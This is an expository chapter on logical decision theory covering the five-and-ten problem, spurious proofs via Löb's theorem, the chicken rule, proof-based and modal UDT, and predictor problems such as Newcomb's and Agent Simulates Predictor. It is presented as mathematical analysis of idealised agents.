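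The agent could fill the gap with an arbitrary estimate, but experience may never correct a bad one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows this for an agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor. A logical inductor estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them. The agent takes whichever bill has the higher expected payoff at the market's prices.

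Suppose one trader holds most of the money and bets that the agent would get less than $5 if it took the $10. The agent then takes the $5. This voids any bets about taking the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round. Garrabrant regards this as the same phenomenon as the spurious counterfactuals that arise in proof-searching agents.

### How a proof can make itself true

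Vladimir Slepnev described an agent of that kind in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The agent searches all proofs up to a maximum length for sentences of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Taking that action makes the "if" part true, so the agent receives the proven payoff if its proof system is sound.

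Therefore, this agent never chooses an action because of a falsely high payoff. If it proved that taking the $5 would pay $1,000, it would take the $5 and would have to receive $1,000, but taking the $5 doesn't pay that much. This rules out another failure that the LessWrong wiki describes, in which an agent deduces that it will never take the $5 and then, because a false statement implies anything, "proves" an enormous payoff for taking it. According to the wiki, however, an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself.

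But the guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. The proven payoff of another action can be far too low, and the agent will never find out. A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that the same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. The agent's probability function assigns 99% to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements are true, so checking the function for confidence in false statements would not reveal the fault.

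Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and he constructed an example in 2012. Fallenstein analysed the problem under its present name in a technical note from a December 2013 workshop. The version below is from Demski and Garrabrant and consists of two programs:

- **The universe, U(),** runs A(). It returns 10 if A() returns 10, and 5 if A() returns 5.
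- **The agent, A(),** spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 is better. Since taking the $5 is not better, one would expect the agent to find no such proof. But let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

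1. Inside PA, suppose that P is provable, with a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof of a sentence with x greater than y, either P or another one, so A() returns 5.
3. U() returns whatever A() returns, so U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() returns 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. The second half of P is an implication with a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
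5. PA has now proved "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no error.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains the failure more simply. In this universe, P is equivalent to "A() = 5". If the agent takes the $5, both halves of P are true, and if it takes the $10, it receives $10 and the second half is false. The program therefore contains a hidden rule that if it can prove it will take the $5, it takes the $5. The post compares this to an agent that can drink coffee or kill itself, and that kills itself if it can prove that it will. By Löb's theorem, this agent kills itself, even though proving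 that it will do so gives it no reason to.

### Why the correct proof does not help

The agent can also prove the correct sentence, "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 10", which follows easily from the universe's code. But here x is 5 and y is 10, so the sentence does not meet the condition for returning 5, and the program does nothing else with it. The search continues until it reaches a spurious proof.

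The two proofs also do not contradict each other. One implies that U() = 0 if the agent takes the $10, and the other implies that U() = 10 if it does. Both can be true because the agent does not take the $10.

The same argument does not prove that the agent takes the $10. The mirror image of P is the sentence "if A() = 10, then U() = 10, and if A() = 5, then U() = 0". For Löb's theorem to apply, PA would have to prove that the agent returns 10 if this sentence is provable. But the agent returns 10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5. A proof of the mirror sentence excludes such proofs only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Two FairBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect for a similar reason, because Löb's theorem leads to whichever action the program takes when it finds a proof.

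Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but only proofs within the search limit affect the agent. The derivation therefore needs the bounded form of the theorem, as the length-limited FairBots did. If the limit is large enough, the spurious proof fits within it, because the proof can describe the search without reproducing every step. The proof has to include the limit itself, but writing one million takes only seven digits. If the limit is too small, the agent finds no spurious proof and takes the $10, so a longer search can make it do worse.

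*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges step 2 of the derivation. Even if P is provable, the search might first find a proof in favour of the $10 and stop, and the agent cannot prove that this won't happen. This objection wouldn't apply to an agent that searched only for P, but the post argues that such an agent's failure would be uninteresting, since its programmer would have told it to look for one arbitrary sentence.

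Demski and Garrabrant's program differs from both of these agents. It accepts any sentence that favours the $5 and ignores those that favour the $10, so it returns 5 whenever its search stops. Step 2 therefore holds for this program. The objection does apply to an agent that acts on the first proof it finds in favour of either bill.

### Whether the example is rigged

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by writing a program that needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. Only this difference leads it to take the $5. In the comments on their *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier presentation of the same material, one reader argued that returning 5 is not a failure, because the program never tries to maximise anything. Demski answered that an agent's design should be judged by how well the agent does. He added that someone who had never heard of spurious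 proofs might write such a program by accident, and recalled that someone had seriously proposed something like it.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives the best defence of the default. Some agents that search for proofs avoid the problem, such as one that acts only when it has proved that its action will earn at least $7. This agent takes the $10, which makes the "if" part of its proof true, and it never needs a statement about the $5. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, because it then relies on statements about actions it will not take.

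The problem can affect realistic agents as well as ideal maximisers, even though realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available. A realistic agent could have a fallback action and depart from it only if it finds a proof, within a time limit, that another action does better. Fallenstein calls such an agent a "meliorizer". If the fallback is the $10 and the alternative is the $5, it can fail just as Demski and Garrabrant's program does. Improving on a fallback is a sensible way to design an agent, so the default is less contrived than it looks. If the fallback were the $5, the agent would take the $10 and the flaw would go unnoticed.

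Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent with no default, which acts on the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But this depends on the universe being simple. If U() runs a long calculation before it returns 10, the correct proof has to follow the whole calculation. A spurious proof in favour of the $5 can skip it, since it only has to show that the agent never takes the $10, so it stays about as long as before and may become the shorter of the two.

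This point comes from Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where the agent's code favors neither action. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. In this universe, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The program looks only for a proof that the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and at most 5 if it takes any other action. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

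Slepnev made this proof searcher malicious on purpose, but he worried that someone might build a bad one by accident, for instance by having it start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. He added that if the long calculation ended in 0, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof. Demski similarly points out that every search has to examine proofs in some order, and that people who build theorem provers do not usually expect that order to affect which theorems are true.

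These examples show that valid proofs alone do not ensure a good choice, though not that every agent that acts on its first proof will fail. The Löbian argument applies to such an agent only if no proof in favour of the $10 comes first, and there is no general way to establish that. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) proposes a chicken rule as a remedy, under which the agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it will not take.

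Another complaint is that the problem comes entirely from using the wrong kind of "if". *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that researchers used logical implication in place of a counterfactual so that they could reuse existing proof systems, and should not be surprised that this has limits. This is a fair diagnosis of the derivation above. An agent that replaced its own program with the constant 5 or 10 inside U() would immediately get the right payoffs. But conditional probability, which is not logical implication, also fails when an agent knows its own action, and so do the prices in Garrabrant's market. Logical implication has to be replaced with something that also works when copies and predictors are present.

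### Whether uncertainty helps

Many people suggest that a real agent would never be certain of its own action, because even if it knows its source code perfectly, it cannot know everything about the hardware that runs it.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent can be 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem and still have the usual trouble within that 95%. Suppose it accepts the spurious counterfactual there and values both bills correctly in the remaining 5%. It then values the $5 bill at $5 and the $10 bill at

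0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10 = $0.50

so it takes the $5. It would have to put the chance of facing the problem below one half before the $10 looked better.

Uncertainty about hardware removes the 0/0, but the value it supplies may be absurd. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the cosmic-ray problem, the agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10 and the damage subtracts 100. The agent then values going right at 10 − 100 = −90 and goes left.

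It doesn't matter that cosmic rays are rare, because whenever the agent considers what would be true if it went right, it concludes that a ray has struck it. This belief is accurate, since every agent of this kind that goes right is damaged. But if the agent goes left only because of this reasoning, it gives up the better path to avoid damage that a deliberate choice to go right would not cause.

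A commenter on *Decision Theory* proposed a more careful use of uncertainty, in which the agent always keeps a tiny probability ε of taking the other bill. Suppose the agent has proved that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. It takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 − 5ε. But the $10 actually pays 10, so the agent's true average payoff is 5 + 5ε. Taking the $5 no longer makes the spurious statement true, so the Löbian argument fails.

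Garrabrant replied that this is exploration because the agent sometimes takes the $10, and that its uncertainty would be unjustified if it never did. He also tried to restore the problem by adding a twin that runs the same code and a checker that pays both nothing if they choose differently. The agent might then prove that its twin takes the $5, which would make the $10 look worthless. The commenter answered that the agent could not prove what its twin would do, because the twin would also have a small chance of deviating. They did not settle the matter, but the exchange shows the difference between being uncertain about one's action and actually varying it. Only forced exploration gives the agent evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid.

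### Why people take the ten dollars

People can think about their own choices and still take the $10 without difficulty. One reader therefore asked Demski what part of human decision-making was supposed to be hard to formalise.

Demski answered that people may make absurd predictions too, but harmless ones. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, except perhaps if she were blind. That prediction is silly, but it still makes the $5 look like the worse option, so she takes the $10. A formal agent can get stuck in the reverse position, where it takes the $5, knows that it does, and makes an absurd prediction about taking the $10. It is hard to imagine this happening to a person.

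People choose easily, so some workable method exists, but this doesn't show that they have correct beliefs about what they would get by acting otherwise. Another commenter suggested that people reason with a simplified model of themselves, built from their own past and what they hear about others. A third said that when he imagines making the worse choice, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never make it. Demski agreed that this experience is common, but said the difficulty is specifying which facts an agent should be blind to so that it reliably gets good results. Drescher had raised the same question in 2009.

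One could also deny that there is any alternative to imagine. On this view, an agent that examines its code and sees that it takes the $10 should not go on to consider taking the $5, because anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov objected that examining the code is pointless unless the result can affect the decision. Before it looks, the agent needs a response to every result it might find, including that it takes the $5. Only one of these results is possible, but the agent cannot tell in advance which one.

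Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the problem looks easy because people see it from outside. Whoever writes down the two programs has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, and can try different agents in its place. The agent, however, is part of a single world in which it acts in only one way. They study the case because it is hard to say what would follow from the action the agent doesn't take, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They are not worried that the ability to infer their own actions will cause future machines to make mistakes.

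## Newcomb's problem for an agent that searches for proofs

In the five-and-ten problem, a program takes the smaller sum because it proves a spurious counterfactual about the larger one. The same error is possible in Newcomb's problem. If a program could prove that it takes both boxes, it could also prove that taking one box would pay nothing, because a false statement implies anything. Slepnev (2011) prevented this error in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* by using a rule that Vladimir Nesov had devised, and proved that the resulting agent takes one box.

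### The universe, the agent and the chicken rule

Slepnev writes the problem much as Dai did, as a universe program U() that runs the agent A() twice, first to determine what goes in the opaque box and then to make the choice. A() returns 1 to take the opaque box alone and 2 to take both boxes.

The agent has the source code of both programs and a halting oracle, an imagined device that says whether any program halts. It uses the oracle only to learn whether a sentence has a proof in some formal system S, such as PA. To do this, it asks whether a program that searches for such a proof would ever stop. The agent then follows three steps:

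1. If S proves that A() does not return a, for some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had stated it that April as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev later described a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much neater result there.

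One reader doubted that a halting oracle could answer questions about programs that use the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks about proof searches, which are ordinary programs that don't call the oracle. The sentences these searches try to prove do mention programs that call it, but the only assumption S needs about the oracle is that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

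### Why the agent takes one box

The proof uses two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U() without any analysis of A(), because the two runs of A() return the same result.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". By Lemma 1, S also proves that the payoff would be 1,000,000. These payoffs contradict each other, so S proves that A() does not return 1. But then the chicken rule makes the agent return 1, so S has proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

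A sound S therefore never triggers the chicken rule. In step 2 the agent finds proofs that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and in step 3 it takes one box.

The chicken rule also solves the five-and-ten problem. S proves from the universe's code that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. If S also proved the spurious sentence "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take it. The Löbian argument works only if the spurious sentence becomes true once it is provable, but the chicken rule would make it false.

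In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, S proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates. Slepnev had no good solution for players with different programs or different payoffs.

He had been dissatisfied with the length limit on his 2010 agent's proof search, because nothing in the universe program determines what the limit should be. Removing the limit did not help, since the agent might then stop at a spurious proof before reaching the correct one. With the oracle and the chicken rule, S proves exactly one payoff for each action, so neither the limit nor the order of the search matters.

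This avoids having to say which conditionals are spurious. A reader suggested a direct test, which would count a conditional as spurious if its shortest proof refutes its "if" part or proves its "then" part outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

### What the formal system cannot prove

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "A() does not return 1" would make S inconsistent. A reader corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound", a distinction that can change the agent's choice.

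Suppose S is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", a theory that is consistent but unsound. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S proves that every sentence has a proof in S. If the agent checks action 1 first, S proves that the agent will find a proof of "A() does not return 1" and so will return 1. S therefore proves that the agent does not return 2. Because S is consistent, the oracle reports no proof against action 1, but it reports one against action 2. The chicken rule then makes the agent take both boxes, and it gets $1,000.

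A sound S cannot prove which action the agent takes. If S proved that A() returns 1, it would also prove that A() does not return 2. The agent would then return 2, so S would have proved a falsehood.

One reader thought this undermined the result, since the argument from the two lemmas proves that the agent returns 1. But that argument assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself, so it requires a stronger system. If S is PA, then ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is probably enough. An agent that used ZFC as its S would also take one box, but proving this would require a system stronger than ZFC. S can prove Lemma 1 but not Lemma 2, because Lemma 2 says that certain sentences have no proof in S. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if S proved that even one sentence had no proof in S, it would prove its own consistency.

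In Slepnev's view, this ignorance makes the comparison of actions meaningful. The agent is deterministic, but this is "just out of the formal system's reach". One can add either "A() = 1" or "A() = 2" to S without creating a contradiction, so one can reason coherently about what would follow from each action.

Nesov at first thought that this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but he soon found it less interesting, because one could get the same effect by replacing the agent, wherever it occurs in the universe, with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. Finding every occurrence is the hard part of the problem. The chicken rule avoids this search only because the agent applies it to itself.

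The account of the untaken action is also odd, since in it the agent takes both boxes only because S has supposedly proved that it will not. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff does not depend on why the agent takes both boxes, but it hurts the agent in the Troll Bridge problem, where the reason for acting affects the payoff.

### An agent that knows its search order

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) bears on whether anything less drastic than the chicken rule is enough. It studies a simple class of agents without the rule. For each action, such an agent goes down a list of that action's possible payoffs, asking the oracle whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and stores the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favour of the higher-numbered action.

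The lists are part of the agent's code, so PA can prove facts about the order of the search. This is dangerous because the Löbian argument works only if PA can prove that no competing proof will stop the search first.

Benson-Tilsen proves that for each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. PA proves the true payoff, so the agent stores that payoff unless it finds a proof of another one first. If PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every conditional about the action, including the one with the first payoff on the list, and the agent stores that payoff.

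In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill.

1. Inside PA, suppose it is provable that the agent does not take the $10.
2. Every payoff for the $10 is then provable, so the agent stores the first on its list, which is 0.
3. For the $5, the true payoff and the first payoff on the list are both 5, so the agent stores 5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5. PA has proved "if it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, then it does not take the $10".
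5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

Now suppose the agent first tries 1,000 for both bills, although neither can pay that much. If PA proved that the agent does not take one of the bills, the agent would store 1,000 for that bill and then take a bill with 1,000 stored. It would receive only 5 or 10, so PA would have proved a false statement about what that bill pays. PA is sound, so this cannot happen, and PA does not rule out either action. The agent therefore stores the true payoffs and takes the $10.

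Other orders can also succeed. Apart from ties, the agent takes the $5 only if the first payoff it tries for the $10 is less than 5 and less than the first payoff it tries for the $5.

| Tried first for the $5 | Tried first for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 3 | $10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 |

In the middle row, PA cannot rule out that the agent stores 0 for the $5, in which case even the spurious value of 3 for the $10 would be higher. The Löbian argument therefore fails. But the agent's success depends on which action pays more. If the payoffs were swapped, so that taking the $5 bill earned 10 and taking the $10 bill earned 5, an agent with the same lists would take the $10 bill and earn 5.

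Benson-Tilsen's corollary generalises this. An agent that does not know the payoffs in advance can be sure of choosing the best action only if, for every action, the first payoff it tries is either impossibly high or the highest possible. Otherwise, in some universe, the agent never takes the action whose list starts with the lowest payoff. In that universe, another action pays more than this starting payoff, and the action the agent never takes pays even more. The proof lets that action's payoff be arbitrarily large. If only a few payoffs are possible, starting slightly below the top for one action can also be safe.

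Trying an impossibly high payoff first works much like the chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent would not take an action, that action would immediately appear to pay more than any real outcome. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way for these agents to guarantee the best result.

But the class of agents is narrow. They have a halting oracle, a finite number of actions and a search order that PA can prove facts about. Their payoff depends only on the action they take, and PA can prove the true payoff of each action. In a universe this simple, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges, the agent could find the right payoffs by asking what payoff an arbitrary program would get by taking each action in its place. He avoids this method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction. The corollary shows that no other search order is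 safe for these agents, but not that every successful agent must play chicken.

### Searching from the best outcome down

A simpler agent searches outcomes rather than actions. Soares and Fallenstein call this method proof-based UDT in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn for a proof in PA that the action leads to that outcome, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes the alphabetically first action.

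In Newcomb's problem, the list of possible payoffs is $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. The agent finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box without working out what taking both would yield.

The agent can run the same search over policies. Soares and Fallenstein apply it to retro blackmail, where the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. PA proves that if the agent's program refuses to pay, the researcher's analysis of the same program also yields a refusal, so she never releases the virus. The agent finds this proof while still considering the best outcome, so it refuses.

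Unlike FDT, proof-based UDT needs no ready-made graph, because proving a connection between the agent's output and the outcome requires finding the agent's copies. Slepnev likewise notes that the agent in his model can still work out that it should take one box when the universe program is scrambled, if S can prove that the scrambled program is equivalent to the original. This is a substantial advantage, although it depends on S being able to find the connection.

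The method needs no separate chicken rule because the order of the search serves the same purpose. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would therefore stop while considering the best outcome and take either the ruled-out action or another one that provably leads there. Taking the ruled-out action would mean that PA is unsound. If the agent takes the other action, it gets the best outcome, because a sound system proves only true conditionals.

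Spurious counterfactuals can thus remain, but only where they don't change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem and checks the $10 bill before the $5 bill. PA can prove that the agent takes the $10, and therefore also that taking the $5 would yield 10, but by then the agent has already found its proof about the $10.

Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, expresses the method in provability logic, the formal logic of the symbol □. This version is known as modal UDT. In the simplest case, the agent is a sentence A, which counts as acting if it is true, and the outcome it wants is a sentence O that may depend on A:

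A ↔ □(A → O)

The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting would bring about O. If O is the sentence A itself, the agent acts exactly when PA proves "if A, then A". PA does prove this, so A is true and the agent gets what it wants. If O is "not A", then A is true exactly when PA proves that A is false. By Löb's theorem, A is then equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false, so the agent does not act and again gets what it wants.

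Provability logic is decidable, meaning a computer can settle any question stated in it. Researchers have used this to write a program that works out what modal UDT does in small problems, even though the agent's definition requires an oracle.

It also makes general theorems possible. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any other decision rule that provability logic can express, on problems where PA can prove that the payoff depends only on the action taken. Modal UDT does at least as well as the other rule if modal UDT's proof system is sound and can prove what the other rule does and earns.

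If the system proves that the other rule takes action a and gets outcome o, it also proves that modal UDT would get o by taking a. Modal UDT searches outcomes from best to worst, so it finds either this proof or a proof of an outcome at least as good. According to a comment on the result, a strong enough consistency axiom removes the need for special axioms for each problem. The theorem also holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

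However, no single proof system is strong enough for every such problem. For any version of modal UDT, one can construct a problem that computes what that version does and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else. A version with a stronger proof system can do well on that problem, but one can construct a corresponding problem for it too.

### Where the method breaks down

Soares and Fallenstein accept the need for an oracle because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a program that someone could run. They worry more that the right proofs may not exist. In a universe with random events, PA may be unable to prove that any action leads to a particular outcome. The same can happen when other agents search for proofs about the agent, and some opponents can exploit its ability to prove what they will do.

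If a payoff has no proof, Slepnev's agent gives up. A reader proposed treating unproved payoffs as zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run but did not want to call its choices optimal. Abram Demski, commenting on Slepnev's post, suggested treating the outcomes as expected values and searching for proofs of lower bounds on them. This would cover many more cases, including those with known probabilities, but he thought it might still be unrealistic because it used none of the existing work on logical uncertainty.

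The chicken rule has a different drawback, which is that the agent prevents itself from ever deducing in S what it will do. A predictor that relies on proofs in S can't deduce this either, though Slepnev's predictor avoids the problem by running the agent. Benson-Tilsen finds the strategy unappealing but takes his corollary as small evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs cannot avoid it.

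The best-to-worst search is less severe, since an agent that checks the $10 first can prove that it takes the $10. But if it checks the $5 first, it takes the $5 exactly when PA proves that it does not. The sentence "the agent does not take the $5" is then equivalent to the statement that PA cannot prove that sentence, like the sentence Gödel used in his incompleteness theorem. The agent takes the $10, but PA cannot prove that it does.

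It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the chicken rule. The rule limits what S can prove about the agent, and without it the agent may end up taking the $5. However, the rule never applies if S is sound, so the agent might delete it to save time. Demski and colleagues proved that some updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged, but this does not settle the question because those agents maximise expected utility and do not search for proofs.

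A more basic difficulty appears in applying proof-based UDT to a program other than itself. Suppose a program can choose High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code says "return Low". The best action available to it is High. However, PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would pay 3. If the method checks Med before High, it therefore reports that Med is best. Checking High first gives the right answer, but only by luck, because the proof it finds is just as spurious. An explicit chicken rule does not help, since it would pick whichever of High and Med it checked first.

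This error does not arise when the agent evaluates its own options, because the agent then takes whatever action the method returns. A proof that the agent does not take Med would make it either take Med, which is impossible if PA is sound, or take an action that really does lead to the best outcome. "Return Low" ignores the method's answer, so PA can prove that it does not return Med.

One response is that a program that always returns Low has no choice to make, so there is nothing to get wrong. Soares and Fallenstein take this seriously and ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. But the payoffs in the example are clear, and most people would say that the program would have earned 3 by returning High. Proof-based UDT does not reproduce this judgement, so it cannot be a general account of what would follow if a program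 returned something else. It still gives good advice to an agent that follows it, at least where the right proofs exist.

The chicken rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent conditions its beliefs on each policy it might follow, so the problem of spurious counterfactuals becomes the 0/0 problem. In his comments on cousin_it's post, Demski says a chicken rule would still be useful because it would keep these conditional probabilities well defined. In the obvious version, the agent immediately takes any action it assigns probability zero.

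Benson-Tilsen warns that this may not be enough. He considers a 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities but can know those probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. In that framework, the rule might only force the probability of an untaken action to be infinitesimal (smaller than every ordinary positive number). Even if the conditional probability is then defined, it may still be as misleading as in the cosmic-ray case.

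Readers of Slepnev's post proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random instead. He replied that the agent's copies would all have to make the same random choices, which is unrealistic in cases such as the prisoner's dilemma. Benson-Tilsen sees the problem as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty. An agent that has not worked out every consequence of its own code could be unsure what it will do without having to sabotage its reasoning.

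## Predictors weaker than the agent

In the previous section, the agent had a halting oracle and the predictor ran the agent's program. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent's computing power makes it poorer. The predictor is too weak to run the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and resources. The agent can run the predictor to work out what is in the opaque box before choosing.

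If a UDT agent runs the predictor and finds that the opaque box is empty, it assigns probability 1 to the box being empty, even when it supposes that it takes only that box. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better, as it would if the agent had found the box full. The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the predictor could tell that an agent would take only the opaque box, that agent would get $1,000,000.

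### Why the proof search fails

Vladimir Slepnev published a formal model of the problem in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a similar model, in which the agent can search PA proofs of any length. The predictor can search only proofs of up to N symbols, but it uses ZFC, a stronger theory that can prove PA is sound. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

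The agent uses the best-to-worst search described earlier. The predictor can work out the result as follows:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it to the end and prove whether the box is full. ZFC can prove that PA is able to do this.
2. Suppose the box is full. Then PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. It cannot prove the same of taking one box, because the agent might act on that proof and would receive only $1,000,000, which would make PA unsound. The agent takes both.
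3. Suppose the box is empty. PA cannot prove that either action yields $1,000,000 or more, since the agent would act on the proof and be disappointed. It does prove that taking both yields $1,000. The agent again takes both.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short, so if N is large enough, the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

The predictor succeeds because its proof covers both possible forecasts, so it does not need to know its own forecast in advance. It also does not have to run the agent's enormous search.

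The agent does well if it and the predictor swap proof methods, so that the predictor searches all proofs in PA and the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols. Because the agent's search is now finite, ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it finds no proof of a higher payoff.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
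|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs of up to N symbols | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| ZFC proofs of up to N symbols | All proofs in PA | One box | $1,000,000 |

A commenter on the post pointed out that in the losing case, the agent's proof system (PA) cannot prove that the predictor's (ZFC) is consistent. PA therefore cannot rule out that ZFC proves falsehoods, which would make the forecast worthless. One could argue that an agent with so little reason to trust the predictor is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" without also proving "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000".

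The first of these conditionals is true, and PA can prove it from facts about the predictor alone. Unlike the proofs of spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem, this proof does not go through the agent's own search. But the conditional holds the forecast fixed while supposing a different choice, as CDT does, even though the predictor made the forecast by reasoning about how the agent chooses.

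A reader of *Another attempt to explain UDT* asked why a UDT agent wouldn't take one box anyway. An agent that can calculate what is in the box can in effect see inside it, and UDT takes only one box even when both are transparent. Slepnev answered that existing versions of UDT find no proof that one-boxing leads to a forecast of one-boxing. The predictor could follow the agent's reasoning only if the agent used a small part of its computing power, but the agent does not know that it will stop so early, and these versions have "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

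One can easily patch the agent for this one problem, for example by making it first look for a very short argument for taking one box and act on it at once. Slepnev wanted a general theory under which an agent would do this when appropriate. An agent can also generate the harmful proof without losing anything, as long as it does not act on it.

### Whether the predictor is only a rock

Vladimir Nesov objected that the predictor in this problem might as well be a rock, because its forecast does not depend on the agent's decision. Whoever states the problem has merely chosen a rock labeled "two boxes" instead of one labeled "one box". On this view, the agent has no better option, and it is a mistake to compare it with an agent that faces a different rock.

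Drescher accepted that the forecast does not depend on the decision in the sense UDT then used, but he doubted that this was the right sense of dependence. UDT's own verdict could not settle that question. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai replied to the objection by spelling out the predictor's reasoning. The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT1.1, that UDT1.1 takes into account any mathematical fact it works out, and that the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes. Unlike a rock, a predictor that reasons this way would reach a different conclusion about a different program.

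Someone who shares Schwarz's view of the transparent boxes can accept all this and still say that the agent, which knows the box is empty, chooses correctly. FDT's answer depends on whether its graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the forecast.

### The number game

The same weakness appears in bargaining. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human has only heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor.

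The human reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. She writes 9, the agent writes 1, and so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1. She should not write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a first-mover advantage. They find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

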